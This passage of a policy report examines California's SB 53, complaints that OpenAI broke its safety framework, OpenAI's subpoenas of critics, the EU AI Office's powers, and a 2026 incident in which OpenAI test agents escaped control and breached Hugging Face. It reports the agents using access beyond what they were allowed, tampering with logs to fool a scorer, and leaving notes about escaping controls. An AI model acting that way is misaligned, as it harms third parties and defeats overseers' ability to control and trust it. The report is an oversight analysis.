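Two other parts of the framework also count against OpenAI's reading. A separate table has an entry for long-range autonomy, under which OpenAI would require a "misalignment" safeguards report for a model that is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity requirement would add very little to that entry if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. An appendix also lists the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, one of which is that the model cannot act autonomously. Listing that claim would be odd if the requirement never applied to models that lack autonomy.

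At least one outsider had also read the framework this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It mentions no exception for models that lack autonomy.

So the Midas Project probably has the better reading of the text. But the appendix also supports a better defence than the one OpenAI chose. OpenAI could accept that the requirement applied and argue that it met the requirement because GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously for long enough to be dangerous.

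This defence depends on mixed evidence. The appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy that show the model cannot act in the dangerous way described. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of this kind and had to "lean on proxy evaluations". It also said the model's results on simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. However, the model solved none of the complicated multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rarely acted covertly, although it was very good at sabotage when instructed. On this evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been safe to use internally, but OpenAI had not shown this to the standard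 in its own appendix.

A court might still side with OpenAI. The framework calls its required safeguards "guidelines" and its examples illustrative, and it leaves the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can then accept or reject the group's advice. Before SB 53 became law, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had concluded, as their paper's title states, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, the legal duty to comply with the framework may require very little of the company.

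Ambiguity is only a partial excuse under SB 53. The law forbids misleading statements about compliance but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, which might well cover OpenAI's note. It has no such exemption for failing to comply with the framework. OpenAI had no further duty if the note only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified version and justify the change.

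### What the attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the February complaint since then. It might be investigating quietly, or might have decided that OpenAI was right. It might also lack people who can judge whether a model has long-range autonomy, given that OpenAI itself has trouble measuring this.

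In late September, the California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a separate investigation into the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

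In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Midas Project had raised a similar concern nine months earlier about the models OpenAI used internally. The breach is enough to explain the lawsuit, so the complaint did not necessarily lead to it.

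### A simpler complaint in September

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September 2026, which are easier to check than the first. In May, OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier would require particular precautions.

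OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. If the attorney general counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the new document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This defense might be adequate for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk.

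If OpenAI never assessed the models for loss of control, it seems to have broken a promise in its new framework. If it did assess them, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results with each release. To answer both charges, OpenAI would have to show that some of its published results amount to a loss-of-control assessment, even if it didn't label them that way.

The February dispute depended on how to read a table and on how autonomous a model was. Anyone could check the September complaint by searching three system cards for the tiers. Cameron and Gordon found that accusations work best when they are this easy to verify, and by that standard the September complaint is much stronger. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that under SB 53 the companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them.

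The same fact makes the law easy to game. OpenAI was vulnerable to the complaint because it had promised specific tiers for specific risks. If a developer had promised only to "assess risks as appropriate," the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to check. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover a list of topics, but its wording is loose enough that companies may respond to complaints like these by promising less.

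### How much developers publish

Both complaints relied on documents that OpenAI had chosen or been required to publish. The best measure of how much such material exists is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. They score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about how it built a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-5), how the model works and how people use it. The score measures only disclosure, so a company can score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

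The team scored 10 companies on 100 indicators for the first edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The best scores were between 47 and 54.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 (Amazon) | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 (Adept) | 85 (BigCode) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) | 95 (IBM) |

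All eight companies that the team scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by an average of 19 points, which suggests that being scored encouraged them to disclose more. The gains varied widely, with 50 points for AI21 Labs and one for OpenAI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) concluded that the progress had since reversed. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happened once people were using their models. Part of the 18-point fall probably reflects changes to the index rather than less disclosure. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it also added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But tougher criteria alone seem unlikely to explain falls as large as Meta's, from 60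 to 31, which Stanford HAI reports.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models in 2025. The team had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that writes its own report can point to obscure disclosures that outsiders might miss, or add new ones, so the scores for those six may be a little low.

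For a group like the Midas Project, the range of transparency scores matters more than the average, because how much a watchdog can find out depends mostly on which company it is watching. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives IBM 95 and xAI 14. It shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses were far more open than the rest, especially about how they had built their models. Their openness does not help much with monitoring the best-known chatbots, whose makers also sell to the public.

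No edition of the index has appeared since SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has made developers more open. A high score would not have settled the February dispute either. To settle it, the Midas Project would have needed OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, which the company published only in summary, and records of when OpenAI employees began using GPT-5.3-Codex and how widely they were using it.

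### A watchdog with one employee

Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee as recently as October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). In a 2024 funding application, Johnston wrote that the group had started that summer with less than $25,000 and volunteer help. With these resources, it had campaigned for an AI coding start-up to test its model for dangerous capabilities, and the company responded by publishing an acceptable use policy. It had also helped lead a petition against OpenAI. The group refuses direct corporate contributions from the companies it monitors or their leaders. This protects its independence but rules out donations from the people with the most money and interest in the subject.

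A budget of this size pays for reading system cards and comparing them with promises, but leaves very little for lawyers. This became clear in August 2025, when OpenAI served the group with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that can be sent to people who are not part of the lawsuit. The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI over its plan to restructure. Johnston learned of it from a roommate, who messaged that a man was at their door with legal documents.

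OpenAI asked the Midas Project for more than bank records. The Decoder reports that it demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Johnston said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to" and what the group had told them. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas. According to Particle News, the subpoenas that reporters saw sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode received a subpoena in early August and that Calvin received another personally. The San Francisco Foundation received one after leading a petition that asked the attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

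Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Several groups had become active against OpenAI after Musk challenged its restructuring, and the company wanted to know who was paying them. Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards.

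OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was funding its critics, since he owns a competitor and a group that relies on donations can be a front for a rival. According to Kwon, Encode had also sided with Musk in the dispute. But six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied that Musk had funded them. The Midas Project had criticised Musk's xAI even more harshly than OpenAI. OpenAI could have tested its suspicion by asking for records of money and messages from Musk and his companies. It did not need to know which former employees had talked to Johnston or what campaigners had told members of Congress.

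None of the groups seems to have published what it spent on responding. The clearest harm to the Midas Project was difficulty getting insurance. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena, and suggested that making critics uninsurable could silence them as effectively as intimidation. Other groups complained that the subpoenas slowed their legal work. Such problems would be minor for a company of OpenAI's size, but dealing with them can take up much of a one-person organisation's year.

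The subpoena did not stop the Midas Project, which published its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex less than six months later. The subpoena's effect on OpenAI's staff is harder to know. An employee who had seen how widely the company was using the model internally could have told Johnston what the system card left out. But SB 53 would not have protected them for doing so, and they would have known that OpenAI had already tried to obtain a list of Johnston's sources.

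## What regulators learned about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five months earlier, when the Midas Project questioned OpenAI's control of its internal models, its only evidence was published documents. The breach gave outsiders more evidence because it had a victim, Hugging Face, which detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

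### Who knew what, and when

The table below marks where each fact came from. Hugging Face, the victim, first described the breach in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI gave many of its own dates in an August technical report. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both summarise that report. The press entries rely on Reuters, whose main July report appears in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. "Public record" means an authority acted openly. "Compulsory process" means a company gave the information to an authority that had the power to demand it.

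| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI staff see test agents using the internet without permission | Developer, in August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff let the test continue | Developer, in August |
| 8 or 9 July | The models start to break out | Developer (8 July), press (9 July) |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Victim |
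| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects the attack and stops it | Victim |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it | Victim |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Developer, in August |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | Developer, in August |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were responsible | Developer, in August |
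| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | Developer |
| 24 July | Reuters reports that OpenAI took days to notice | Press |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | Victim |
| 28 July | Reuters reports that the models also hacked a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company | Press |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Public record |
| 10 August | A California official tells lawmakers that the breach was not reportable | Public record |
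| August | California announces a formal investigation | Public record |
| Late August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Public record |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Developer |
| Late September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Public record |
| By mid-November | OpenAI tells California that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times | Compulsory process |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Public record |

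Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions from its logs, but on 16 July it still did not know which model had carried them out. By then it had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so the FBI was probably the first public authority to hear of the breach. However, Hugging Face could not have told the FBI that OpenAI was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) first announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Three days later, sources told Reuters that the company had realised its role only after reading Hugging Face's post. A spokeswoman replied that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. The August report supported Reuters' account on the main point, showing that OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' role until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI's statement may still be true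 in a narrow sense, because its staff did trace the attack to its own models after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

The alert on 19 July may have concerned an attack on OpenAI itself rather than the one on Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents began breaking into the company's own systems that day and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI may therefore have identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach partly because its agents began another attack six days after Hugging Face had stopped them.

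The alert on 27 June is more damaging, because it came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. No outsider could have learned this from the models or from Hugging Face's logs. It is an example of hidden action that the public knows about because OpenAI chose to publish it.

Others had to ask OpenAI for its records. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, personally asked the company to release redacted records of what the agents had done (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that it had asked to analyse the agents' behaviour. But Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident. Mission Local says their review began with events on 26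 June, while Forlini says 7 July. Either way, the review did not cover May or whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly to the warnings.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

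The breach involved a model evading its developer's control, which California's law lists as a catastrophic risk, but it was too small to qualify. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that such an event counts only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Nobody seems to have been hurt, which also ruled out the categories of incident that require actual harm.

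It is less clear whether the incident fit the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions so that the test's automated scorer would accept their answers as legitimate. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The law also requires that the deception materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and the office could reply that fooling a scorer does not. Snow gave the office's view 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings.

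OpenAI identified its models as the source on 20 July, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. The duty to report would have mattered more for incidents that nobody had announced. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

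State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and to be able to shut them down. An outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance every year, and companies would have reported safety incidents to the attorney general, according to Fortune (2024).

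Wiener may be right that the breach would have been reportable, but a duty to report does not help while the developer is unaware of the incident. SB 1047 could have led to earlier disclosure only if OpenAI had treated what it saw in May and June as safety incidents, and its staff evidently did not think them serious enough to stop the test. An annual audit might easily have missed events that unfolded over two months, but it would have had a better chance of exposing longstanding weaknesses, such as monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar argument to Mission Local, saying the bill would have let the state start requiring audits and obliging companies to prevent such incidents.

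OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Newsom's office replied that the law "was designed to be updated".

### Regulators cannot ask about what they do not know exists

SB 53 has a more general weakness in how it covers models that only the developer's own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the same weakness in laws and proposals elsewhere. When a developer sells a model, outsiders learn about it even if the developer doesn't cooperate, because users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Outsiders have none of these sources for a model used only internally.

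Regulators normally establish that a law covers an activity before they demand information about it, judge whether the company has complied and penalise any violation. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence breaks down for internal models. Whether a law applies may depend on how much computing power the developer used for training, what the model can do and how staff use it. But regulators often cannot demand that information until they have shown that the law applies.

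A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would have to know which company to ask, and a developer could use a powerful model internally for years without giving them a reason to ask.

New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register with the state every two years. Officials there therefore know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. California has no register but receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that these summaries contain only the company's conclusions, which officials cannot independently check, and that neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of the duties.

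Kwon and Casper expected incident reports to help only after something had gone wrong. Regulators might hear about an accident but remain "blind to the trajectory that produced it". They contrasted this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

### How far the breach bears this out

The breach fits the argument closely up to 16 July. OpenAI described the model that led the attack as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Regulators had no obvious reason to ask about this model or suspect it was getting out.

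OpenAI's announcement gave regulators enough detail to specify which records the company should keep. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including everything about the "pre-release model" it had mentioned. They based their account of the breach on news reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it could keep such tests under control.

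It is hard to tell whether this letter changed anything. In late August, OpenAI was still pausing some work and delaying GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. But it had already announced stricter controls on 21 July and said they would slow its research.

Alabama then demanded answers under subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, four of which quote OpenAI's announcement or Reuters. One request stems from three unnamed sources, who told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's controls. The 15 attorneys general repeated this in their letter, and Alabama then demanded the notes and a record of what OpenAI had done about them.

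The subpoena also shows a limit to Kwon and Casper's argument. Alabama demanded all documents about any other unauthorised intrusion by any OpenAI model, without needing to know whether others had occurred. Once one incident has given a regulator grounds to investigate, the regulator can ask about all similar incidents.

A broad request still depends on an honest and complete answer, and a regulator that does not know what information exists cannot tell whether any is missing. For example, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On 28 July, it had publicly described "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed credentials.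 The two statements may be compatible, since many of the more than 80 incidents could have been minor or never left OpenAI's systems, but nobody can judge that from the total alone.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had AI-assisted monitoring and the expertise to analyse thousands of actions within hours. Even so, it could not identify the attacker, and if OpenAI had not come forward, the culprit might still be unknown. Other incidents raised weaker alarms:

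- OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report that Mission Local cites. The public did not learn of OpenAI's role until about September.
- The intrusion at Modal Labs' customer became public when the company's technology chief spoke to Reuters, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) explains.
- When the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, there was no outside victim. OpenAI revealed this in its August report.

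So a victim can solve the problem Kwon and Casper describe only if it notices the attack and somebody traces the attack to the developer. The most relevant remedy they discuss is a requirement to keep auditable records that regulators can inspect periodically. An inspector who read OpenAI's alerts in late June could have asked why the test was still running. Kwon and Casper warn that such patrol oversight needs inspectors with enough technical expertise to understand what they find.

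### California's lawsuit

Less than two months after serving its subpoena, Bonta's office sued OpenAI's foundation and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or interferes with a whole community, and the state can ask a court to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. A nuisance claim does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, the threshold that kept the breach outside SB 53's reporting rules.

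The other incidents are important because a court is more likely to order changes if the danger continues. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI could answer that it has since fixed the faults. The court will also have to decide how far to extend a doctrine better known from cases about lead paint and opioids.

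The other theory is that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. According to Bonta, the company said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In February, the Midas Project had also compared OpenAI's promises with its conduct, but it lacked the internal records that Bonta has a better chance of obtaining.

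The state attorney general suing OpenAI seems to have little internal evidence so far. He makes his allegations on "information and belief", a standard formula for claims that a plaintiff cannot make from personal knowledge. He complains that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, METR and Redwood, which OpenAI had invited in on agreed terms, saw far more of the agents' activity than he did, even though he has the power to demand records. However, this is only one side's account, given about seven weeks after the September subpoena. The lawsuit gives the state further ways to obtain documents and to question witnesses under oath.

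Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to the complaint and Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Taking away profits could deter a large developer far more than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, because it removes the gain from risky conduct. But the amount would be difficult to calculate. The model that led the attack was never for sale, so the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned or saved by testing its models carelessly.

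OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI published a lot, including facts that embarrassed it, but it decided what to publish and what the independent reviewers could examine, an arrangement Bonta is trying to replace.

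### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta reported similar behaviour. According to Axios, both companies made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, about models they were testing before release. Mission Local reports that SB 53's reporting rules did not cover these incidents either.

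OpenAI admitted its involvement after Hugging Face announced the breach, whereas Anthropic and Meta publicised their incidents themselves. Regulators have good reason to encourage voluntary disclosure, and suing every company that disclosed an incident would discourage others from doing so. But developers that disclose voluntarily can also choose when to do so and how much to reveal. The timing of the disclosures suggests that Hugging Face's announcement did more than California's reporting law to make these incidents public.

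California has sued only OpenAI, although Bonta has said that his team is looking closely at Anthropic too. Treating the companies differently may be justified, since his case depends both on the intrusions and on allegations that OpenAI ignored warnings and gave assurances it knew were misleading. To find out whether Anthropic had similar warnings, his office would need the company's internal alerts and staff messages about them, the kind of records it is still trying to get from OpenAI.

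## The EU AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine AI developers under the AI Act, a law passed in 2024. Through its AI Office in Brussels, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover just for giving regulators an incomplete answer, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

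The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, usually because it is very capable, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to a European Commission summary. Until August 2026, the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. PPC Land reports that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

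### From an information request to a fine

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act set out the Commission's powers. The Commission publishes these articles online with short summaries.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance | It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
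| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint outside experts to test it | The company's information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

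If the Office suspects that a developer skipped part of its risk assessment, it can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" or go straight to an information request. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the company then risks a fine for not replying.

If a company's answers are not good enough, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators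 were doing.

Even this would not uncover what a company does in secret, such as shortening safety tests. However, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff.

Under Article 93, the Office can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so its hardest safety cases will usually depend on having staff who can test a frontier model. The developer can also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

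To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the Commission's file with other parties' secrets removed. If the Commission fines the company, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to act, and each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of about ten years.

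In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million on fines for withholding information or access. But Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% cap for withholding as for breaking the Act's other rules. If the cap for withholding were lower, a developer with something to hide might do better by refusing to answer.

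These fines can far exceed California's $1 million per violation. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. With the 20% chance of detection and 50% chance of sanction from the first deterrence example, the expected penalty would be €60 million, enough to deter a breach worth €40 million. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it is supposed to reserve for grave cases.

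It also assumes the Commission is willing to act. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European exporters far more than the fine costs the developer.

Even a willing Commission may take years to fine a developer. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but did not fine the company until December 2025. At a similar pace, a case opened this winter would produce a fine around the end of 2028, when the model would already be obsolete.

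### How many people do the work

Published figures for the Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. The earliest figure below is from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament. The others come from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (McNeil, Stan, 2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

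| Date | Who is counted | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole Office | More than 125 | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | Whole Office | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | AI safety unit | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | The unit that evaluates advanced models | 36 | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | "Additional" people | 38 | McNeil |
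| Around 2 August 2026 | Safety unit and compliance unit together | 71 | Politis |
| During 2027 | New posts in those two units | About 40 | Politis |

The figures of 36 and "over 40" almost certainly refer to the same unit. A few departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, would explain the gap. Subtracting either figure from 71 leaves about 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit. The rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting AI research and the use of AI in health care.

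McNeil's article implies that 38 additional people were about to start monitoring companies, but Politis reports that the Commission had only advertised new posts and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The numbers are so close that they probably describe the same recruitment drive, in which case adding them would count the same people twice. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

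Only about 40 people now specialise in how the most advanced models could cause a disaster, and they cover every developer of such models worldwide that sells to Europeans. The compliance unit's workload is also growing. This year's amendments to the Act made the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those built into very large online platforms (*Article 75* of the Commission's online edition). This closes one of the gaps in the Grok case. Because xAI built Grok's standalone website and app on its own model, the AI Office can enforce the new ban on "nudification" tools there.

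Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain, which campaigns for strict enforcement, arrived at 160, so the number is best read as an informed opinion. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

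The Commission would have to add about 16 people a year to get from 111 to 160 in the three years after 2027. Even that may be difficult. In autumn 2025 the Office planned to recruit 35 people by the end of the year, but by the following summer it had reported a net gain of only about 15.

### Why the Office struggles to hire

Transformer gives pay as the first reason the AI Office struggles to hire technical staff. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, taxed very lightly. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said this would be a good salary in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so the Office cannot offer more to a candidate it badly wants, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute has paid above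 normal civil service rates.

Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit's were both still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks there is no formal quota for each of the 27 nationalities but "an implicit political desire" for balance, which narrows the choice further. Many Europeans who qualify have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as Paris or London to Brussels. At least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025.

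Better pay would help with some of this, but the citizenship rule may be the more damaging constraint because it applies even to people who would accept a lower salary to do the work. The Office has attracted such people. Its safety unit's early recruits included a researcher from Oxford and RAND, an engineer from Google and a specialist from the UK institute, and Virkkunen said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

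### The first information requests

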